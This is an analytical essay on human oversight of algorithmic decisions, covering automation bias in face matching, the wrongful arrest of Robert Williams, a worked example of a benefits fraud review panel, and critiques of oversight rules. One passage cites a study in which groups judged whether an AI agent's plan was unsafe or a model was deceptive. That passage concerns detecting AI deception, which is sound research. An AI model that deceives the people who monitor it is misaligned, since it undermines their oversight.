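The European rule requires reviewers to have the "necessary competence, training and authority". White and colleagues' results suggest that an employer would have to test people for competence, rather than assume they have it because they do the job every day. Good reviewers also differ in how they decide. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, compared forensic examiners with super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. The two groups were similarly accurate, but the super-recognisers decided quickly and confidently and leaned towards "same person". Two super-recognisers checking the same match might well lean the same way.

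### What happens when the computer speaks first

Under Article 14, the reviewers know the software's conclusion because their job is to confirm it. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured how much such knowledge affects people. They gave volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper and analysed the answers of 343 people. Some saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer or another human. Each pair had one label in half of the booklets and the other in the rest, so the labels carried no information.

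When shown two different people, participants accepted them as a match 25 per cent of the time if the label said "same person" and 17 per cent of the time if it said "different people". The labels changed how much similarity participants required before saying "same", but did not make them worse at seeing differences between faces. More participants said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone than said so about computers, yet a human's verdict swayed them as much as a computer's. A second reviewer who knows that a colleague has confirmed a match is therefore likely to lean towards confirming it too.

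Like the insurance clerk, these reviewers could record their own answer before they see the computer's. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 people did this. They looked at each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds, gave an answer, saw the verdict of a simulated system that was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and then answered again. The advice raised their accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent. But on the 774 occasions when the system was wrong, participants abandoned a correct answer 138 times. This happened far more often when they had called their first answer a guess.

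Writing an answer down first did not stop people from deferring to the system, though it produced a record of every time they did. The experiment had no group that skipped this step, so it cannot show whether the step reduced deference. The faces had also disappeared by the time the system's answer appeared, and a real reviewer who could look again might be more likely to keep a correct answer.

Participants would have been more accurate if they had accepted every verdict. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, reviewed earlier face-matching studies and likewise found none in which people helped by a system beat the system alone. This is a weaker argument against human reviewers than it seems, because under the European rule they can only block identifications the software has made. Wrongly blocking one could let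 a banned fan into a stadium, which may do less harm than wrongly accusing a visitor.

In their first experiment, Kokje and colleagues told 94 participants that a system was 95 per cent accurate, 70 per cent accurate or of unknown accuracy. The system was the same each time and was right about 93 per cent of the time. When the system was right, participants did worse with the 70 per cent claim than with the 95 per cent claim, but when it was wrong, its mistakes harmed their performance less. A provider that gives overseers an honest, high accuracy figure, as Article 14 seems to encourage, may therefore make them less likely to catch the system's rare mistakes.

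### What a second person adds

The best-known evidence for using several people comes from Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*. They gave a difficult face-matching test to forensic examiners, other trained reviewers, super-recognisers, fingerprint examiners and students, and to four algorithms developed between 2015 and 2017. Individual people's performance varied widely, and the algorithms performed within the human range. The psychologist David White, who worked on the study, said in a university press release published by Medical Xpress (2018) that several examiners together were more accurate and more consistent than one. Combining one examiner with the best algorithm gave the best results.

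This is weaker support for the European rule than it first appears, although both combine people with an algorithm. In the study, the examiners answered without seeing the algorithm's answers, and the researchers combined the answers afterwards. Under Article 14, the two reviewers start from the software's answer. The law requires them to work separately, presumably from each other, but they cannot work separately from the software because they are checking its match.

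The figures from Howard and colleagues give a rough idea of what a second reviewer could achieve at best. When shown the label "same person", participants accepted 25 per cent of false matches and 72 per cent of true ones. If two such reviewers erred independently, both would accept about 6 per cent of false matches and 52 per cent of true ones, so the stadium would lose many correct identifications under the rule. Whether false identifications would fall that far depends on why the reviewers go wrong.

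A reviewer may make a mistake because they are tired or look at the hair instead of the jaw, and would answer differently an hour later. A second person can catch this kind of mistake, but so can the same reviewer on another day. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, a 2026 study, found that combining several decisions by the same person about the same faces improves accuracy.

Reviewers can also make the same mistake because two faces look alike. Suppose the software proposes 100 false matches. Twenty are close lookalikes who fool 85 per cent of reviewers, and the other 80 fool only 10 per cent. A single reviewer wrongly confirms 25 of the 100, as in the example above. Two reviewers working separately both confirm about 15, nearly all of them close lookalikes, rather than the six we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. A third reviewer would reduce the number only to about 12. Extra reviewers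 help much less when they share a source of error, as judges do when they have read the same misleading file.

This invented example may make the rule look more effective than it is, because the false matches that face recognition software proposes are faces that are hard to tell apart, not random ones. Howard and colleagues point out that people and algorithms may be misled by the same facial features, so a human will find some of the software's errors especially hard to see. They also cite an experiment in which people worked in pairs to match faces. The pairs did better than individuals, but they either did no better than their stronger member or did worse than two people with independent errors should have done.

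### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. Kashmir Hill described what followed in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*, a 2020 article in The New York Times. An image examiner with the Michigan State Police used a still from the shop's security video to search a database of 49 million photographs. The results included an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, which she sent to the Detroit police as a lead. Her report carried a warning in capital letters that the result was not a positive identification or sufficient grounds for an arrest.

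The Detroit police then showed a line-up of six photographs, including Williams's, to a security contractor for the shop. She had never seen the thief in person and had only watched the same video, and she picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. When detectives showed him the still, he held it next to his face to show that he was not the man. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

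Two people had nominally confirmed the software's suggestion. The contractor would hardly meet the European standard of competence, but replacing her with a trained examiner would not have solved the main problem. The software had searched millions of faces for one that resembled a poor image, so anyone who compared Williams with that image was likely to notice the same resemblance. He also stood out in the line-up because the five other men looked less like the image. For both reasons, her choice added very little to what the police already knew.

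A second reviewer would have been useful if they had asked a different question, such as where Williams was at the time. Williams later found a video he had posted from his car on his way home from work, at about the time of the theft.

### Making the second check more independent

An organisation can at least stop the first reviewer's answer from influencing the second. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, recommend that a qualified colleague verify each match without knowing what the first person decided. In their experiment, 149 members of the public compared a criminal's face with three candidates that the software had supposedly found. All the candidates were presumably innocent, and participants could answer "none of them", but 74 per cent picked someone when each face came with a confidence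 score, and 57 per cent did in a second task, when each face came with a short biography. The researchers had assigned the biographies at random, but about half of those who picked someone in that task chose the man with convictions for similar crimes.

The confidence scores made faces look more similar to the criminal's but had no measurable effect on whom people picked. Stewart and Kukucka still suggest hiding the scores until reviewers have recorded a decision, and leaving out biographies. Their participants were untrained, but the people who run such searches in the United States often are too. A report they cite found that only 5 per cent of the FBI agents using face recognition had completed formal training.

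Their results also suggest giving the second reviewer the whole list instead of one face to confirm. The organisation would then act only when both reviewers picked the same face. If 74 per cent of people wrongly pick one of three faces, and no face is more tempting than the others, two people working alone will pick the same innocent person only about 18 per cent of the time. The advantage shrinks if one candidate looks much more like the criminal than the others, because both reviewers will tend to choose him.

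Stewart and Kukucka also propose planting errors by mixing in faces of people who cannot be guilty, for instance because they died before the crime. White and colleagues suggest that passport offices could insert known matches into ordinary work.

None of this helps much against a very close lookalike, because every reviewer is still comparing the same two faces. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition result, or because a witness picked the person from a line-up that followed directly from one. They need independent evidence linking the suspect to the crime. Article 14 contains no such requirement, so two people in Europe could confirm a match in good faith without anyone having asked the person where they were at the time.

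## A worked example: a benefits review panel built on the German pattern

Suppose a public authority sets up a panel modelled on the German local court to review suspected benefit fraud. The panel has one caseworker and two lay reviewers, who are citizens without training in benefits law and serve for five years. A computer system flags claims as fraudulent. The caseworker sees the claimant's data and the system's output, but the lay reviewers see neither. The authority may stop a benefit only if at least two of the three panel members vote for it. The panel, the claimant and the figures about them are invented, but researchers have tested most parts of the arrangement separately.

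### One claim and three votes

Daniel left a warehouse job in January and receives 1,100 euros a month in unemployment benefit. In March, payroll data show that the warehouse paid him 640 euros. The system gives his claim a fraud score of 88 out of 100 and recommends stopping the benefit. The money was late pay for overtime he had worked before Christmas, and the benefit rules allow him to keep it.

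The caseworker has forty flagged claims to review that day. She sees the payment and the score, and tells the two lay reviewers that Daniel seems to have gone back to work without declaring it. When one of them asks if she is sure, she replies that the system is usually right. If the lay reviewers are trusting, they vote with her and Daniel loses his benefit. If they are suspicious, they vote against her and he keeps it, but they would have voted the same way if he really had been working at the warehouse since February.

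Suppose that of every 1,000 claims the system flags, 600 are fraudulent and 400 are honest. The caseworker votes to stop 570 of the fraudulent claims and 200 of the honest ones. Under the same two-out-of-three rule, the results depend on how the lay reviewers vote.

| How the two lay reviewers vote | Fraudulent claims stopped | Honest claims stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Always with the caseworker | 570 | 200 |
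| Always to continue the benefit | 0 | 0 |
| Each by tossing a coin | 435 | 200 |
| On evidence, each right four times in five | 566 | 80 |

Without evidence, lay reviewers can treat honest and fraudulent claims differently only by copying the caseworker. If they always copy her, they add nothing. If they always oppose a stop, they protect every claimant, honest or fraudulent, and the authority will soon abolish the panel. If they toss coins, just as many honest people lose their benefit as under the caseworker alone, and 135 more frauds continue. They might learn a little from how she answers their questions, but she can sound confident and still be wrong.

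The last row assumes that the lay reviewers have seen evidence and make their mistakes independently of each other and of the caseworker. In that case, they save 120 of the 200 honest claimants and let only four more fraudulent claims through. Real reviewers would share some mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

### What carries over from the court

The voting threshold carries over well, because if the vote fails, the authority can keep paying Daniel and reopen the case when new evidence turns up. The authority can also copy the fixed terms and the drawing of lots, so that the department running the system cannot pick agreeable reviewers.

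Letting two lay members outvote the professional is more dangerous here than in court, where the lay judges have at least heard the witnesses. On this panel, two lay reviewers could stop Daniel's benefit over the caseworker's objection without having seen any evidence.

The biggest difference from the court is that the panel has no hearing unless the authority creates one. Daniel is not in the room, and nobody speaks for him. The panel can't question the system as a witness either. The caseworker can run the claim again without the March payment and see the score fall from 88 to 31, but this shows only that the payment affected the score, not why the warehouse paid him.

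The caseworker is also a poor substitute for a presiding judge, who has studied the file and the law and can explain both. She may not know what a score of 88 means, so the lay reviewers depend on her explanation when she is relying on the system herself. A benefits authority may also have thousands of flags to review, whereas a German lay judge sits on about a dozen days a year.

### Hearing the claimant and showing the documents

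The easiest fix is to ask Daniel about the payment. The authority writes to him about the 640 euros and gives him two weeks to reply by letter, telephone or in person. His benefit continues in the meantime. He replies that the money was for overtime he had worked earlier.

Caseworkers often need this kind of information. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) report a trial with eight people who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. They sometimes used an AI tool that drafted questions for claimants and employers. With or without it, they decided they needed to ask something more in 87 per cent of claims. Magesh and colleagues also describe a system that Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect fraudulent unemployment claims. It led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of up to 100,000 dollars.

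In Massachusetts, claimants who appeal against a refusal of unemployment benefit get a short trial with evidence and witnesses. J-PAL's *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States* reports that 47 per cent of them win. People with good cases are probably more likely to appeal, so this is not the error rate for all refusals.

The authority then asks the warehouse for Daniel's payslip, which lists the 640 euros as overtime for November and December. All three reviewers and Daniel receive the same pages. Under its own version of the immediacy rule, the panel may base a decision to stop the benefit only on those pages and what Daniel has said.

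The payslip is more useful than an explanation of the score. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, distinguishes methods that encourage people to consider the evidence themselves from methods that help them understand the system and its reliability. An explanation that Daniel's score was high because of wages in March would be accurate, but the reviewers would still believe that he had worked in March.

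Both repairs would also help a lone caseworker. One telephone call and one payslip would have settled Daniel's case without any lay reviewers. An authority should therefore compare the panel with a caseworker who has heard the claimant and seen the documents. Otherwise, it may credit the panel with improvements that came from the call.

### An advocate against the flag

Many claimants will explain themselves badly or not reply at all, so the authority could pay an advocate to look for innocent explanations and argue against each flag. In the experiments with hidden texts, a second adviser helped people notice what the first had left out. The evidence from real hearings is less consistent.

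Greiner and Pattanayak, in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, studied 207 appeals over unemployment benefit in Massachusetts. They randomly offered 78 claimants free representation by supervised law students. The offer had no detectable effect on their chances of winning, and it delayed decisions by 16 days on average. According to J-PAL, 39 per cent of the claimants without an offer found representation elsewhere, which would have made any effect harder to detect. With so few cases, the trial could also have missed a moderate benefit.

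Another explanation is that the judges in these appeals already did much of an advocate's work: they began the questioning and reviewed documents that officials had collected. Representation helped more in housing disputes. Legal Aid Research summarises two randomised experiments. In New York, tenants with a volunteer lawyer did significantly better than those without one. In Massachusetts, tenants facing eviction did better with an offer of full representation than with limited help.

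An advocate would therefore probably help most on the unrepaired panel, where nobody has asked Daniel anything. Once the authority routinely collects his account and his payslip, an advocate may add little in simple cases. Daniel's benefit continues until the panel decides, so delay matters less here than in Massachusetts, where claimants were waiting for money. A sensible compromise would be to provide advocates only for claimants who dispute the flag or don't reply.

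### Voting before the score appears

The lay reviewers now have evidence, but they may still defer to the caseworker or to the score. So each reads the documents, hears Daniel and records a vote before the caseworker speaks. The caseworker also records her vote before opening the system's output. The three then look at the score, discuss the case and vote again, and the second vote counts.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports results for groups of the same size. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. They then combined the answers of three people at a time by vote, without discussion. On questions that Anthropic's model Sonnet got wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7 per cent of the time, compared with 20.6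 per cent for groups that had first seen three possible answers suggested by the model. A second form of assistance, using Google's Gemini, produced a similar drop.

When the model was right, its suggestions raised the groups' accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. This gain nearly offset the loss when the model was wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5 per cent unaided to 61.7 per cent with suggestions. Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison to prove that the suggestions made groups miss more of the model's mistakes, but randomised experiments also suggest this effect.

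*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which trainee teachers in China chose a response to a classroom problem and a reason for it. Some recorded their choice before seeing an AI recommendation and others afterwards. When the recommendation was misleading, those who judged first had nearly twice the odds of a correct final answer, and their odds of copying both the recommended response and its reason were 60 per cent lower. When the advice was good, they did slightly worse, but this could have been chance.

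This approach is a type of cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they accept a computer's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's recommendations did. However, it was most helpful to people who enjoy demanding thinking, and a panel of citizens drawn by lot will include people who don't.

Forcing people to decide first doesn't always improve overall results. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, one group answered first and saw the AI's answer only when it contradicted theirs. When the AI was wrong, they kept their correct answer 84 per cent of the time. But when the AI was right, they kept their mistake 41 per cent of the time, and overall they did not perform significantly differently from people who received the advice in the usual way. For a panel meant to protect claimants, resisting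 wrong flags may be worth missing some frauds.

The caseworker needs this step as much as the lay reviewers do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the very experienced and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the inexperienced. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave more weight to an AI's estimate, and less to their own, when they were under time pressure.

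Even with the score hidden, all three reviewers know that the system flagged Daniel's claim, because they see only flagged claims. The authority could make them less sure by mixing in some claims that the system did not flag. The reviewers would then also learn what ordinary claims look like, including how often people receive late overtime pay.

### Written reasons and planted cases

If the panel stops a benefit, it writes down which document or statement proves the fraud, and all three members sign. "The score was 88" does not count as a reason. In Daniel's case, the panel would have to write that he worked in March, and it would find no page that supports this.

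The authority should ask for reasons whenever the panel stops a benefit, not only when it departs from the recommendation. Polish job centres required reasons only when staff departed from the recommendation, so agreeing with the computer was less work. There is little direct evidence that written reasons improve decisions. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) lists written justification for overrides among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. Reasons would at least give Daniel something specific to challenge on appeal.

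To find out whether this works, the authority plants cases with known answers. Airports have done the same for years, using X-ray machines that project stored images of knives, guns and bombs onto scans of passengers' bags, typically 1 to 4 per cent of them, and record whether the security officer notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 officers over four years. Officers who did well on the planted images were also better at catching people whom the airport had sent through with real prohibited items. This is good evidence that planted cases can measure a skill that matters in real work.

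But an officer needed about 100 planted images before the score was reliable enough even for a rough sorting into better and worse performers. Buser and colleagues recommend a higher standard when a score has consequences for the individual, and the formula they used implies that meeting it takes about 170 images. A lay reviewer who sits twelve days a year and hears twelve cases a day would see about seven planted cases a year if one case in twenty were planted. Over a five-year term, that is about 35, far too few to judge her individually, so the authority can use the results only to judge its panels as a group. For every 1,000 real claims, it might plant 50 cases, half of them honest claims with false flags and half proven frauds.

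*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar exercises for anyone who works with AI advice. It defines over-reliance as following advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. The panel can make this comparison because it records votes before seeing the score. The paper also warns that staff may become anxious about being tricked, or learn to reject good advice. It recommends explaining each exercise to participants afterwards and checking that it has not harmed anyone.

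The hearing makes it harder to plant test cases, because reviewers can't question an invented claimant by telephone. The authority could instead use closed cases, with recorded statements from claimants who have agreed to their use. Reviewers could not ask these claimants new questions, so the test would not measure how well reviewers question claimants.

### Hours per thousand flags

A caseworker who decides alone and spends 15 minutes on each flagged claim needs 250 hours for 1,000 claims. The fully repaired panel needs about fourteen times as long under the following assumptions.

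| Step | Time per claim | Hours per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Contact the claimant and collect documents | 30 minutes | 500 |
| Advocate prepares and argues | 1 hour | 1,000 |
| Three reviewers read, listen, discuss and vote | 30 minutes each | 1,500 |
| Write the reasons | 15 minutes | 250 |
| Prepare and hear 50 planted cases | 5¼ hours per planted case | about 260 |
| Total | | about 3,500 |

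The lay reviewers account for 1,050 of these hours. If each works twelve six-hour days a year, the authority would need about 15 lay reviewers for every 1,000 flags, or nearly 300 for 20,000.

If the panel saves 120 honest claimants, as in the best case above, it takes about 27 hours of extra work to save each one. At 40 euros an hour, that costs about 1,080 euros, roughly one month of Daniel's benefit. This seems a reasonable price for sparing someone the loss of several months' income and a demand for repayment. The panel would look like much worse value if the reviewers' mistakes overlapped and it saved only 20 people, at about 6,500 euros each.

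The authority can save time by letting the caseworker dismiss a flag on her own. With the figures above, she would dismiss 230 flags and send 770 to the panel, and the total would fall to about 2,900 hours. The lay reviewers could also no longer stop a benefit over her objection, as in Austria's mixed courts. If the lay reviewers were right four times in five, the panel would stop 72 honest claims instead of 80, and 547 fraudulent ones instead of 566. Limiting advocates to disputed cases would save several hundred more hours.

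The caseworker's selection can also bias the lay reviewers. If they know that she has already dismissed the weak flags, they may assume that the remaining claimants are guilty, just as a lay judge may trust pretrial screening.

### Do people improve on the system?

This work is worthwhile only if people add something to what the system can do alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found discouraging evidence for earlier technology. They combined the results of 106 experiments, most of which did not involve generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

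*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a large split behind the average. Combining people and AI produced a gain of 0.46 when the people were better at the task, but when the AI was better, people made its results worse by 0.54. This is awkward for human review in general, since organisations often buy a system because it outperforms their staff.

Newer systems have not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments had also tested the AI alone.

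Other studies in 2026 tested ways to pick the better answer case by case, after people and AI had each answered. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining the answers improved on the AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points. Shi and colleagues found that someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unaided group would be right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 65.3 per cent for Sonnet alone, so the group was often right when Sonnet was wrong. But those cases were hard to identify, and even the best of their practical methods for choosing did slightly worse, on average, than the better of the two sources.

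An authority would still be wrong to let the system decide benefit fraud cases alone, for two reasons. First, average accuracy counts a wrongly stopped benefit and a missed fraud as equally bad, whereas the panel exists because the authority considers the first worse. Second, most of these experiments gave people and AI the same task. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work, although their analysis cannot show that the division was the cause. The repaired panel divides the work too. The system searches millions of payments for unusual ones, which no caseworker could do, and the reviewers find out why the warehouse paid Daniel, which the system could not do from payroll data.

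### Could the panel make a bad system look respectable?

A panel that cannot catch mistakes can be worse than no panel. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by computer, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight. He argues that all of them depend on people catching an algorithm's mistakes, although most of the evidence suggests people cannot do so reliably. The rules therefore give governments a false sense of security and let them introduce systems that they would otherwise have to fix or abandon.

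Green's example from the courts is the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*. The state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's computed risk score in sentencing, as long as they kept their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use the score if it never changes a sentence, and the Court's worries about its accuracy and fairness remain if it does.

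Green also argues that oversight shifts blame to the people with the least power. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, Detroit's police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the detective was among those disciplined. Green considers the decisions made by the chief and the companies that supplied the software more important. Similarly, a benefits authority could tell the public that two independent citizens check every flag, and then blame those citizens when an honest claimant loses his income.

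Some newer evidence supports Green. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. Other results are more favourable to human reviewers. *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) found no automation bias in experiments that included 1,345 civil servants, though a recent scandal over childcare benefits may have made them unusually wary. The Colorado staff used the AI's draft questions unchanged only 22 per cent of the time, and their edits improved the questions, but editing questions is easier than contradicting an accusation of fraud.

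Green opposes letting algorithms decide alone. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could start. Amsterdam's experience suggests early testing is worthwhile. According to an investigation republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city followed ethical guidance in building a system to detect welfare fraud, then found in a pilot that the system was still neither fair nor effective.

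The repaired panel could supply part of the evidence Green asks for, because its planted cases show how many false flags it catches, but it does not answer his deeper objection. Even a panel that caught every mistake would not show that the authority should be searching people's payroll records, and its success would make the searches harder to criticise.

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, agrees that the solution is institutional, but focuses more on designing the oversight itself. He assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and looks to democracies for ways to guard against both. Officials should have to justify their decisions, serve limited terms, decide in groups, check one another, answer to courts and work openly. He adds that two reviewers are too few for a group to judge better than its members would alone, which favours a panel of three over the two-person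 check on face recognition.

Laux and Ruschemeier make a related criticism of the AI Act. They think its rule on awareness of automation bias does too little about the causes of that bias in system design and working conditions.

Laux's principles can conflict. Limited terms make it harder for a department to capture its reviewers, but they also remove reviewers just as they have gained experience. Groups can reinforce their members' mistakes instead of correcting them. An authority can test whether reviewers recognise a false payroll record, but testing whether they treat people fairly is much harder because someone must first decide what fairness requires.

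Laux also distinguishes people who take part in individual decisions from people who check the process afterwards, and the panel needs both. Three reviewers who see Daniel's payslip can save his benefit, but may not notice that the system flags everyone who receives late overtime pay. The authority could give an independent auditor all the panels' written reasons and the power to suspend a type of flag. If forty panels had rejected flags because of late overtime pay, the auditor could have the rule changed so that such pay no longer sent people to a panel.

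### Decisions without a safe default

If the vote fails, Daniel keeps his benefit, but child protection services have no such safe default. Still, there is good evidence that people and an algorithm can work well together in this field.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in an American county. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, they could consult an algorithm's score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. The teams also had the details of the new report and other records that the algorithm did not use, and they could ignore the score.

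Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among the children for whom the teams could see a score. The teams investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy, without investigating more families overall or simply following the score. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They could not test this directly, because the law did not allow the algorithm to decide by itself, so this estimate is less certain than the difference in admissions.

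This seriously challenges Green's pessimism, but it doesn't support review by people who don't have the evidence. Grimon and Mills think the teams' additional information and discussions may have been crucial. The social workers also saw the score while deciding, and it seems to have drawn their attention to relevant parts of the family's history. Hiding a score until after the first vote could therefore remove a useful prompt as well as a source of bias.

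A two-thirds rule would not have helped these teams. If an investigation needed four of five votes, the teams would miss more children in danger. If dismissing a report needed four votes, they would send investigators to more innocent families and run out of staff, since the county could investigate only about 30 per cent of reports. An authority could instead set a different threshold for each step. One worried member might be enough to order a home visit, while removing a child would need a larger majority. If a vote on removal failed, the authority would still have to act, for example by visiting daily until the panel meets again.
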